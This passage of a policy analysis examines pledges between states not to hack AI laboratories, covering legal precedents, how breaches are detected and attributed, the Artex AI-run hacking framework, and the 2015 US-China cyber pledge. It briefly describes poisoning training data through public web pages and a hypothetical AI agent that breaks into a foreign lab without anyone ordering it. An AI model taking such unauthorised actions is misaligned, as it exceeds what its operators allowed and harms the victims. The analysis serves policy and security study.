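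The law on stealing commercial secrets is no stricter. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's entry on espionage, the prevailing opinion is that customary international law does not ban economic cyber espionage, and lawyers disagree about whether the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property protects companies from foreign spies. Some lawyers argue that a state that steals trade secrets is acting like a business and should lose its immunity in foreign courts. If courts accepted this, a developer might be able to sue a government for stealing its model weights.

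A no-entry pledge would therefore restrict some states more than others. It would repeat existing law for a government that shares the African Union's view, while the United States would be giving up operations it considers lawful. The two could still sign the same text if it described the forbidden acts and left open whether they were already illegal. Schmitt and Maurer (2017), in *Protecting Financial Data in Cyberspace*, recommend roughly this approach for operations against data, and add that such a promise might become law if states came to keep it out of a sense of legal duty.

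### A model from finance

In *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed wording for a pledge among the G20 states. A state would not conduct or knowingly support any activity that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions ...", wherever the data are. It would also respond promptly to requests for help when such an operation came from its territory or its citizens. Banks and other private institutions would follow security standards so that the pledge did not make them careless.

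The text does not forbid reading data. Schmitt and Maurer explain that a state may have good reason to read financial data, such as gathering national security intelligence, and that altered data are far more dangerous than leaked data. If nobody can trust a large bank's records, panic can spread abroad, and technical and legal obstacles make altered records hard to repair. Because the pledge did not cover espionage, Carnegie was asking governments to give up only what most already avoided. The United States, for example, reportedly refrained from cyberattacks on Saddam Hussein's financial systems.

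Carnegie's wording would make a good first draft of a no-damage pledge for AI facilities if "model weights, training data and training software" replaced financial data. It would cover poisoned training data, which existing law handles badly. Schmitt and Maurer write that altering data violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or, arguably, a serious loss of function, or if it interferes with the work of government. The law on lesser effects is unsettled, including cases where a private laboratory's machines run normally but produce a corrupted model.

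A pledge against manipulating model weights would also have to cover shutdowns, because a hacker can turn off the cooling without touching them. Schmitt and Maurer describe a version of Carnegie's proposal that protects the availability of critical financial systems, such as clearing houses, but allows brief interruptions because they are reversible. An AI pledge should not copy that exception, because a brief interruption may do lasting harm to a model in training.

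Carnegie also wanted its pledge to apply in wartime. Legal experts disagree about whether data count as an "object" under the law of armed conflict. If they do not, an army could corrupt a civilian laboratory's model weights with few legal limits, a gap the pledge would fill. Schmitt and Maurer made the wartime pledge easier to accept by exempting data that only the military uses, such as military payroll algorithms. AI models are harder to classify this way, since an army and a bank may use the same one.

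The comparison with banks is weakest on motive. An attack on one country's banks can hurt the attacker's own economy, which gave the G20 a common interest in restraint. Ruining a training run in Indiana would do little harm to China, and its government might even welcome it. Corrupting a model used around the world could hurt the attacker, though, because its own companies may use that model. Negotiators also could not point to a habit of restraint towards data centers, after Iran's drone attacks on them in the Gulf.

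### The "zero espionage value" test

Vish argues instead that the United States should no longer tolerate access to systems that have "zero espionage value" and are useful only for harming civilians. She was writing about power stations and water plants, as President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The advantage of her test is that "mere presence is enough," so nobody has to prove what the intruder wanted. A pumping station holds no secrets worth stealing, so a foreign military unit inside its controls can hardly claim to be there for intelligence.

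The test fails for AI laboratories because they are full of things worth stealing. An intruder may be after weights, code, test results or the next release date, and any of these would explain the intrusion better than sabotage would. A government that applied Vish's line to the whole laboratory would have to call ordinary spying an act of aggression, which she was trying to avoid.

The test fits some of the equipment around the servers much better. Fire suppression controls hold almost nothing a foreign intelligence service would want. Cooling and power controls are less clear, because an intruder could learn from them when a large training run starts and how much hardware is running. But a rival can estimate much of that from outside, as researchers at Maryland and Sandia did for eleven sites. Negotiators could ask whether a system holds anything a state could learn only by breaking in.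 By that standard, cooling and power controls would probably be off-limits, but the door system would not, because its records show which researchers work on which project and whom a spy might recruit.

Vish's test also depends on how the operator built the site. If the cooling controls share a network with the research computers, a thief might pass through the controls on his way to the weights, so his presence there would again prove little. A ban on entering the controls would be much easier to interpret if operators separated the two networks.

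Her second condition, harm to civilians, applies poorly to AI facilities, because the public loses no service when a cluster that only trains models shuts down. The ban would need another justification, such as the risk that the victim mistakes an intrusion for the start of an attack.

### Red flags for conduct

Interface's study focuses on what intruders do, whatever the target. It draws on a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers, 34 interviews and a survey that 29 experts answered. It lists seven "red flags" that mark a peacetime operation as irresponsible and argues that victims should respond firmly to them. The flags are injury or death, the spread of fear among the population, interference in domestic politics, physical destruction or major disruption, pre-positioning to disrupt civilian infrastructure, preparation of a military battleground, and loss of control over the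 operation.

Most red flags do not depend on a government's list of critical infrastructure, which is one advantage of using them. Interface points out that German law designates only some hospitals as critical, so norm (f), read literally, would not protect a small one even if patients died. A training cluster that nobody has classed as critical has the same problem under norm (f), but hackers who destroyed its hardware would still raise the flag for physical destruction. The flag for pre-positioning offers less protection, because Interface limits it to providers of civilian critical infrastructure.

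Spying on a laboratory would usually not be a warning sign. Interface treats intrusions into research institutions and defense contractors as mostly intelligence gathering, unlike intrusions into air defenses or warships. The exception is malware with a hidden ability to destroy. If investigators found code in a laboratory's network that could wipe every computer, or that intruders could easily extend to do so, they could reasonably conclude that the intruder intended more than spying. A drafter could use such technical signs to define pre-positioning in a pledge.

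Uren (2025), in the Lawfare newsletter *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, doubts that any of this will change what states do, because he thinks the people who plan cyber operations do not care about norms. Stronger states have mostly carried out destructive attacks on weaker ones, "when they think they can get away with it", and he expects the same of pre-positioning. His main example is Volt Typhoon. Washington badly wants the hackers out of its infrastructure, but the complaint gets lost among its disputes with Beijing over tariffs, minerals and AI technology. He also quotes, with some amusement, a Chinese white paper that condemned cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

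Interface largely concedes the point about norms. According to its study, operators rarely try to follow standards of responsible behavior but do weigh political consequences and the risk of retaliation, and the flags are meant to help victims decide when to impose those consequences. The disagreement is therefore about whether victims will act. Vish's account of ransomware supports Uren. President Biden warned Russia in 2021 that it would face consequences for sheltering ransomware gangs. The war in Ukraine then took up Washington's attention, and by 2023 the attacks had returned.

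If, as Uren argues, states mostly attack weaker opponents, the United States and China each have some reason to expect that the other will not destroy its data centers in peacetime, even without a pledge. That reasoning does not extend to pre-positioning, since in Uren's own example China does it to a state that can hit back. A promise not to damage data centers would therefore be easier to keep than a promise not to pre-position, but also less necessary.

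### Five cases

The table applies the four pledges to five intrusions, on the assumption that the no-damage pledge expressly covers training data.

| Case | No damage | No pre-positioning | No theft | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading staff email to gauge progress | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if no secrets are copied | Forbidden |
| Copying model weights | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
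| Dormant implant in a cooling system | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Altered training data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Intrusion by an AI agent that no government ordered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Reading email is the kind of espionage that governments would least like to give up, and only the no-entry pledge forbids it. The no-theft pledge allows it on paper, but a spy would probably copy the whole mailbox to sort later, and so break the pledge unintentionally by taking attached code and notes on training. To keep email open to spies, negotiators would have to exempt secrets taken by accident, and anyone who stole secrets on purpose would then claim the exemption too.

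The clearest difference between the two narrower pledges and the two wider ones is that only the wider ones would forbid copying weights. Such theft does not obviously raise any of Interface's red flags, it falls outside Carnegie's model, and on the American view of espionage it breaks no general rule of international law. A pledge that covered only damage and pre-positioning would do almost nothing for a developer that mainly fears theft. Even the wider pledges would not apply to an employee who carried the weights out on a disk for a foreign government, unless the text covered insiders as well as hackers.

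A dormant implant in a cooling system breaks the pledge against pre-positioning, but the victim may struggle to be confident that it does. Code that can send commands to the cooling equipment is good evidence that the intruder was preparing to disrupt it. A technician's stolen password is not, since a spy might use it only to read maintenance records. Under Vish's test, if the pledge listed the cooling controls as off-limits, any access to them would be a breach, whatever the intruder's purpose. Costa Rica has described malware as a latent threat, which supports treating the implant as harmful before anyone uses it, though few governments have taken this position.

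An intruder who altered training data would breach all four pledges, provided that the no-damage pledge named data and models. If it covered only damage to the facility, an intruder could ruin a model without breaking the pledge. A state could also corrupt training data without hacking anyone, because developers collect much of their data from the public internet. It could plant corrupt examples on ordinary web pages and wait for a laboratory to gather them. A ban on entering networks would not cover this, but a ban on intentionally corrupting a model would cover both methods. Without the word "intentionally," a government would breach the pledge if its propaganda ended up in someone's training data.

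For the last case, suppose a company asks an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) to find out how good its competitors' models are. The agent breaks into a foreign laboratory and copies the information. No official ordered the intrusion or knew about it. All four pledges are promises about what states do, so in this case no state has broken any of them.

The general law leads to the same result. *Scenario 02* of the Cyber Law Toolkit explains that a state commits a wrongful act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Brazil holds that a private party's conduct is attributable to a state only if the state had "effective control" over the operation, and that the difficulty of tracing hackers does not justify relaxing this test. Costa Rica also attributes to a state conduct that it acknowledges and adopts, so a government that publicly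 defended the break-in and kept the stolen files might become responsible for it.

The answer would probably change if an intelligence agency ran the agent. The agency is part of the state and the agent is its tool, so the state would have trouble disowning the intrusion merely because no person ordered it. A pledge that followed Carnegie's wording might still not cover the intrusion, since it would apply only to what a state does intentionally or knowingly supports. Interface's flag for loss of control fits this case better than any of the four pledges. It covers tools that operators do not fully understand, including AI-written malware that nobody has properly reviewed, and it applies to operations that go wrong by accident. Uren, who is skeptical of most of the flags, thinks this one could persuade policymakers, because governments do not want to stumble into a crisis.

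Negotiators could deal with the company's agent by copying the second half of Carnegie's proposal, the duty to help. The company's government would have to respond promptly when the victim's government asked it to stop an intrusion coming from its territory, and could do so without admitting blame. The African Union thinks that existing law already obliges states to do much of what is voluntary under norm (c), the UN norm on the misuse of a state's territory. Maurer and colleagues argued that a duty to help has another advantage, because the victim no longer has to prove who was responsible before anyone acts, and a government that refuses has to explain why.

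## Detecting and proving a violation

Unlike a duty to help, a promise not to hack AI facilities is hard to uphold unless the victim can sometimes show that the other government broke it.

### Why nobody can inspect restraint

A pledge not to hack restricts what people do, which is harder to verify than the presence of missile silos. Silos are large and fixed, and satellites can see them whether or not anyone intends to use them. An intelligence service can use the same staff, computers and software against a foreign ministry one day and an AI laboratory the next. To rule out an operation against the laboratory, inspectors would have to see everything the service was doing, and no state gives a rival that access.

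Inspectors might not find the hackers in the building they search, because a state can employ them through front companies. The Seattle Times' *Spies for hire* reports that US prosecutors allege Hainan Xiandun Technology, a startup that advertised for Cambodian speakers, belonged to a web of front companies that China's Ministry of State Security controlled. Inspecting a state's AI development is a separate problem and in one respect easier, because satellites can find the data centers.

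Most of the evidence of a breach has to come from the victim, which for an AI facility is usually a private company. The breach remains unproven unless someone detects the intrusion, attributes it and publishes the evidence.

### Detection

Skilled intruders can go unnoticed for years. *China-linked hackers targeting UK infrastructure within days of vulnerabilities being exposed* (Ward, 2026) describes a case from CrowdStrike's annual threat report in which hackers kept their access for 22 months. They got in through an edge device, such as a firewall, that connects a company's network to the internet. Edge devices often keep few logs and run no detection software. When China-linked groups exploited a software flaw to break in, they targeted an edge device 40 percent of the time.

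A government that is actively looking for intruders can find one group and miss another. In the fall of 2023, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told telecom and technology executives at a secret meeting that Chinese hackers could shut down dozens of American ports, power grids and other facilities. According to Globes' *כך הפכו האקרים סינים מגנבים פשוטים לנשק צבאי*, nobody at the meeting knew that Chinese hackers were also deep inside American telecom networks. At one regional airport, the intruders had returned every six months to make sure they could still get in. Two logins a year leave defenders little to notice. An AI developer presumably monitors its model weights more closely than an airport monitors its office network, but it has many other systems to monitor.

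### Attribution

Investigators usually identify hackers by comparing their tools, servers, working hours and targets with those of earlier intrusions. This comparison is less reliable when groups share tools. In April 2025 hackers broke into an American non-profit that tries to influence US foreign policy. One of their malicious files had already been used in attacks by a China-linked group called Space Pirates, and another Chinese group had used a variant of it, according to The Hacker News' *From Log4j to IIS, China's Hackers Turn Legacy Bugs into Global Espionage* (2025). The security firms that investigated said such sharing made it hard to tell which group was responsible, though they still linked the intrusion to China. A victim of a broken pledge could tolerate that uncertainty, since the promise would bind China as a whole. Tools that anyone can download are a greater problem because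 they don't narrow the search to one country.

Investigators may also identify the hacker correctly and still not know whether he was working for the state. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs an American think tank, told The Seattle Times that China's Ministry of State Security pays its contractors for a working day and leaves them free the rest of the time. Some contractors have mixed espionage with fraud and extortion. If one of them stole a model's weights in his own time and sold them, Beijing could truthfully say that it had not ordered the theft. Mraz (2026), in *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that states also use criminals and their tools for their own ends, and that the resulting confusion can delay responses and increase mistrust. The report also defines "false flag" operations, which attackers stage to look like someone else's.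 A third country that wanted Washington and Beijing to quarrel would have a reason to stage one.

### Publication

The UN experts of 2015 wrote that accusations against states should be substantiated, but the best evidence is often what a government least wants to reveal. In the case Buchanan describes, NSA operators obtained very strong proof by tracing Chinese hackers to the computers they worked from. Publishing it at the time would have led the hackers to change computers. Victims also have reasons to stay silent, and Globes found that the exact locations and other details of the infrastructure victims were closely guarded.

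When a company publicly blames a state for an attack without publishing its evidence, others have to take the claim on trust. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations, and said "with high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind them. According to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, the company relied on the digital infrastructure the hackers used and on "other clues". China's embassy called the claim "unfounded speculation". In Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers and which organizations they had targeted.

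Governments have done better with Salt Typhoon, the group behind the telecom intrusions. Euro2day's *Στοιχεία από κάθε Αμερικανό έκλεψε κινεζική κυβερνοεπίθεση* describes a joint statement that the United States, Britain and six other countries issued in 2025 after a year of investigation. Investigators linked the campaign to at least three Chinese technology companies that, according to the statement, worked for China's military and civilian intelligence services. The companies had been active since 2019, so the accusation came about six years after they began. The campaign had reached more than 80 countries, which probably gave investigators many places to look for evidence. After an intrusion into a single AI laboratory, one company and one government might hold all the evidence.

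### The chain in numbers

A calculation with illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured, shows how quickly the uncertainties add up. Suppose a state breaks its pledge, and the victim has a 0.5 chance of detecting the intrusion within a year. If the victim detects it, investigators have a 0.6 chance of naming the right state. If they name the right state, there is a 0.4 chance that the victim's government has evidence it is willing to publish. The proof rate, q, is the chance that all three happen:

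q = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

On these numbers, the victim would prove about one breach in eight, although none of the steps looks hopeless. Improving publication could help most. If governments could always publish, q would rise from 0.12 to 0.3, compared with 0.24 for perfect detection and 0.2 for perfect attribution.

Governments can also make accusations without proof, and others must then decide whether to believe them. Suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to keep or break its pledge. If the rival breaks it, there is a 30 percent chance each year that the victim detects the breach and accuses the right state (0.5 × 0.6). If the rival complies, there is still a 10 percent chance each year that the victim blames it for someone else's intrusion.

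In a hypothetical group of 200 such rivals, 100 cheat and 100 comply. Over a year, the victims accuse 30 of the cheating states and 10 of the complying ones. Of the 40 accused states, 30 are cheating, so an accusation raises an observer's belief that a state is cheating from 50 to 75 percent. Of the 160 states not accused, 90 are complying, so a year without an accusation raises the observer's belief that a state is complying only from 50 to 56 percent.

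An accusation therefore changes the observer's mind much more than a quiet year does. If the rival behaves the same way every year and each year's outcome is independent of the others, five quiet years would raise belief in compliance to 78 percent. After a single accusation, it would take five quiet years for the observer to think compliance more likely than not. One in four accused states would be innocent. An observer who ignored accusations and waited for published proof would learn even less from silence. With q at 0.12 and no false proofs, a year without proof raises belief in compliance to 53 percent.

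Accusations are evidence of a violation only if governments make them more often when they have cause. If a government accused its rival every year regardless of what happened, its accusations would carry no information. China and the United States accuse each other often, though not quite that indiscriminately. Mail.ru's *В Китае заявили об усилении кибератак США на военные учреждения КНР* cites a Chinese claim that foreign state organizations carried out more than 600 cyberattacks on important parts of China's defense industry in 2024.

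### Which pledge is easiest to check

A promise not to damage AI facilities is the easiest to check of the four pledges that two governments might exchange, because an operator notices when the cooling stops. The exception is poisoned training data, which can go unnoticed because it doesn't interrupt operations.

A breach of the pledge against pre-positioning is harder to detect because an implant waiting for commands does very little. But it has to stay in place, so defenders get another chance to find it each time they search.

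A theft may be over before anyone looks for it. In one campaign against schools and universities that the security company Kaspersky studied, the hackers moved between machines, stole passwords and exported a database in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The theft of model weights is easier to detect than the theft of most secrets, because the files are so large that copying them could cause an unusual surge of outgoing traffic. CISA advises organizations to watch for such surges, but copying a few pages of notes on how to train the model would not cause one.

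The pledge not to enter the networks at all is the hardest to check because it also covers the quiet breaches that narrower pledges leave out. An intruder who reads one mailbox with a stolen password looks much like its owner. If the victim had a 0.9 chance of noticing a shutdown and a 0.2 chance of noticing someone reading email, and the other two steps stayed as before, the proof rate would be 0.22 for the shutdown and 0.05 for the email. Under a no-entry pledge, the victim does not have to prove the intruder's purpose, but this helps only if the victim finds the intruder.

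### The Artex intrusions

Late in 2026 the United States had to make an attribution of this kind in public. On December 4 The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably broken into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The hackers appear to have used Artex, a free program that lets an AI model run much of a break-in. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Artex gives the model a command shell and a shared record of its discoveries, and divides the work among several AI agents.

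Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had entered one of the systems, an unclassified one that the CIA and other agencies use to analyze public information. According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that summarized the Times report, the attribution rests on the hours when the hackers were active and the kinds of networks they targeted. Both clues are circumstantial, because Chinese criminals keep the same hours as Chinese spies and Russian intelligence would also want access to an FBI database.

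Finding that Artex was used in an attack proves little about who used it. The GitHub user Autumn-27 published the program in July 2026 and withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have each linked it to a different China-aligned group. Google's investigators have seen extortion gangs use it, and CrowdStrike thinks an individual in China probably used it against South Korean financial institutions. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's November alert about Artex did not connect the program to the agency breaches or blame China for them, and that Microsoft's findings do not show that the group it studied was responsible.

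American officials attributed the intrusions publicly, but they may have better evidence that they have not published. The Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the charge as "politically motivated disinformation", and outsiders cannot settle the matter. President Trump did not press it, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." The intrusions targeted government agencies, so they would not have broken any pledge about AI facilities, but an AI company that found the same traces in its network could prove no more.

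### What AI-run hacking changes

For now, AI-run hacking is easier to notice than hacking by a patient human. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Some national security agencies also expect AI hacking tools to enter decoy systems by mistake, because the people using the tools currently prefer speed to stealth (Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026)).

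Speed still helps the thief. The FBI warned that Artex's noisy traffic may set off alerts but leaves defenders little time to react, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Some intruders gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. An alert that arrives too late to stop a theft is still useful as evidence that a pledge was broken, but it is much less useful to the developer because nobody can take back copied weights.

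AI also changes what investigators find. In an 11-day campaign in October against more than 200 organizations, CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a human operator ordered AI agents, in Chinese, to extract administrators' passwords and look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's detection software, among other things. Such transcripts could reveal what the intruder wants. For example, an order to find the shutdown commands for a cooling system would be hard to explain as espionage. But investigators need access to the attacker's records, and careful intelligence services will learn to protect those records. Orders in Chinese also don't prove that China was responsible, because anyone staging a false flag can write in Chinese.

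Other clues to an attacker's identity are getting weaker. An AI agent can work through the night, so the hours of activity matter only when a person steps in. In Kaspersky's case, the operators restarted their server mostly during business hours and wrote comments in Chinese, but Kaspersky still did not name a known group. The choice of AI model is also a poor clue. The FBI found that Artex users mostly chose Chinese models, above all from DeepSeek, because they are cheap, capable and have few restrictions, which would appeal equally to an American or Russian criminal.

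The company that supplies the AI model hackers use can be a valuable witness, as Anthropic was in 2025, when it watched the hackers through their accounts. If hackers use DeepSeek's service, any records of their activity are in China. If they run an open model on their own machines, no supplier can observe them. Anthropic would also be an awkward witness to a breach of an AI pledge, since it might be the victim.

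The number of intrusions may matter most. CrowdStrike counted about 45 AI-run attacks in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended. As more criminals and amateurs break in, a victim who finds an intruder has more suspects and more chances to blame the wrong one. If the chance of accusing an honest state rose from 10 to 20 percent in the illustrative calculation, an accusation would raise belief in cheating only to 60 percent. The number of victims is also uncertain. CrowdStrike said the October campaign compromised about 140 organizations, some of which it identified with only moderate confidence, and it confirmed what the hackers did once inside for nine of them.

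### Could an AI laboratory catch the intruder?

On the day of the Artex story, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the third of the five levels on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminals. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets the third level.

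Anthropic replied that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its security because attackers could use the information, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it has several layers of protection and uses AI in them, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. RAND did not respond to Reuters.

Reviewers without access to a company can hardly test whether its staff would catch an intruder, so their rating is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's own admission is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to make its security sound worse than it is. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed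 Hackers* (2026). But it softened the admission by adding that no leading developer had reached the required level.

A laboratory could in principle be easy to break into but good at detecting intruders afterwards, and detection matters more for enforcing a pledge. No outsider can currently judge how good either company is at detection. If the Chinese government accused an American laboratory of inventing a break-in, the laboratory would have to choose between keeping its defenses secret and proving its case.

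### Proposed remedies

One proposal is an independent international body that investigates intrusions and publishes its findings. Microsoft called for one in 2017, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The same year, RAND researchers proposed a consortium of independent experts that would exclude governments. Such a body could make accusations more credible, especially to countries that trust neither Washington nor Beijing. But it would need the laboratory's raw logs, copies of infected machines and a map of the network. From these, its staff could learn which detection software the laboratory uses, which machines it does not cover and how long the intruder went unnoticed. The operator in the October campaign ordered his agents to collect this kind of information.

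The body could exclude experts from rival states, but Beijing would then call it a Western club. It would also be unlikely to receive evidence that one intelligence service had obtained by hacking another, so it might miss the best proof. If it were a UN body, an accused state could use the consensus rule in New York to block its creation. Beijing might still be willing to discuss the idea, since its embassy responded to the Artex story partly by calling for new international rules on cyber security.

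Joint forensics would go further by letting investigators from both governments examine the evidence together. This could work well when both suspect a criminal gang. When one government suspects the other, a joint examination would show the suspect which traces its hackers had left and which sensors had caught them, and the next intrusion would avoid both. Investigators could limit the damage by examining only systems the attacker used outside the laboratory, such as a rented server in a third country. Those would reveal little about the laboratory's defenses beyond what was in any files the attacker had already stolen. Although allies are not the ones who need convincing, joint work is much easier among them, as the Salt Typhoon statement showed.

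A third idea is for laboratories to share their security logs in advance, so that nobody can accuse them of forging evidence later. Complete logs would reveal the names of researchers, the systems they use and perhaps the timing of training runs, much of which a foreign intelligence service would otherwise have to break in to get. A laboratory could instead deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral party. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs, and it reveals practically nothing about their contents. After a break-in, the laboratory could release a few relevant entries and show that it had not changed them since the deposit. CISA already recommends a related practice, storing logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform (MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). Fingerprints would not identify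 the intruder or stop a laboratory from forging an entry before depositing it.

Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and expert help. That would do nothing to convince China, but it could improve detection, and a laboratory would reveal its weaknesses only to its own government. The other remedies mostly improve attribution and publication. If they raised the chance of correct attribution to 0.9 and of publishable evidence to 0.8, the chance of proving an ordinary breach would triple, from 0.12 to 0.36. The chance would still be about 0.14 for an intruder who quietly reads email, because the victim notices such intruders only one time in five.

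## How earlier promises not to hack were kept

Between May and November 2015, governments made three promises not to hack each other in specified ways. Russia and China agreed not to launch "computer attacks" on each other. The United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, and the G20 then adopted nearly the same rule. None of these promises mentions AI, but they are the best available evidence of what states do after signing such a pledge.

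### What Washington and Beijing promised

The United States and China made their pledge on September 25, 2015, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. In the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), both governments agree not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same wording, so neither side could later claim to have made a narrower promise.

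Because of the condition about intent, either government could still break into the other's ministries, steal a weapon design for its own army, or hide code in a power grid without breaking the pledge. Much theft of personal data also fell outside it. For example, US prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals in 2020 with hacking the credit reporting agency Equifax, according to Fortune's *China's new combative response to hacking from the U.S* (2020). An intelligence service might want credit records to find foreign officials with debts, rather than to help a company.

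Both governments also denied doing what they renounced. In The American Presidency Project's transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), President Obama says that the US government does not engage in economic cyber espionage for commercial gain, and Xi says that China opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets. Neither government named a program it would close, so there was no official baseline for measuring compliance.

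The two governments also did not appoint anyone to check whether the promises were kept. They set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. The dialogue was to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, so a government could answer every request promptly and still go on stealing. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions", and that his government would watch carefully.

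Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this, and asked only that governments not sponsor such hacking and that they act against it when they learn of it. The concession was reasonable, but it let China answer any later accusation by saying that the hacker had acted on his own.

### Threats before the promise

The pledge followed sixteen months of American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, this was the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with commercial cyber espionage. That August the department charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on American military aircraft, and he later pleaded guilty.

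In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people involved in significant hacking. By late August, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On September 16, nine days before the deal, he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

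Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Obama still threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who persisted after the deal. He said at the news conference that he could punish hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively", so the pledge did not protect them from punishment for past hacking.

### FireEye's count

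The most detailed public evidence on what Chinese hackers did next comes from FireEye. Its analysts reviewed 72 groups that they suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and found 262 network compromises from early 2013 to mid-2016. They defined a compromise as a successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of the 262, 182 (about 70 percent) affected American organizations.

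FireEye documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the summit.

The figures for the last few months are the least reliable, because in June 2016 the analysts could count only intrusions already discovered. Some of the break-ins under way that spring probably came to light later, so the true number for May 2016 may have been well above five. The start of the decline is more certain, because investigators had had two years to find the intrusions of 2014. The count also depends on who FireEye's customers were, since the 262 cases came from companies and agencies that had hired the firm to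 investigate, according to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*.

Intrusions continued after the deal. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In one of the ten examples in its report, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them. In another, a group that had been in an American software company's network since 2012 came back in early 2016 and looked at files on a navigation project. FireEye did not report seeing anything except passwords leave the network after the deal in any of the ten examples, although some groups had packed up files as if to take them.

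The theft of the navigation files shows why the pledge was hard to apply, since such software is useful to an airline, a shipping company or a missile force. FireEye wrote that it could not classify thefts of this kind without seeing what the thieves did with the data afterwards, and the victim almost never sees that.

### Why the hacking fell

In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its pledge (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016)). The decline in Chinese economic cyber-espionage began before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it. The wish for a successful summit probably explains part of the drop in the summer of 2015.

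The indictments fit the dates better, since they came in May 2014, just before the decline began. US officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had scaled back its theft from American companies after the indictments. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, also credited them, along with embarrassment over a 2013 report by his earlier firm, Mandiant, that exposed the same army unit (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*). He had a commercial interest in believing that such reports work. The 2013 report alone does not seem to have been enough, since the count was still above 70 fourteen months after it appeared.

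FireEye also considered Xi's reforms a factor. He took charge of a new central group on internet security in February 2014, and his campaign against corruption threatened officers who used state resources for private gain, which would include hacking for a company on the side. Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with the study on Xi's role. But Xi did not reorganize the army's cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force until December 31, 2015, after the steepest part of the decline.

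FireEye found no coordinated shift in the groups' behavior. If an order from the top had caused the decline, whether prompted by the reforms or the pledge, the groups should have changed at about the same time. One group used the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016 to break into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Another apparently stopped attacking American organizations but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, and kept using hacked American servers.

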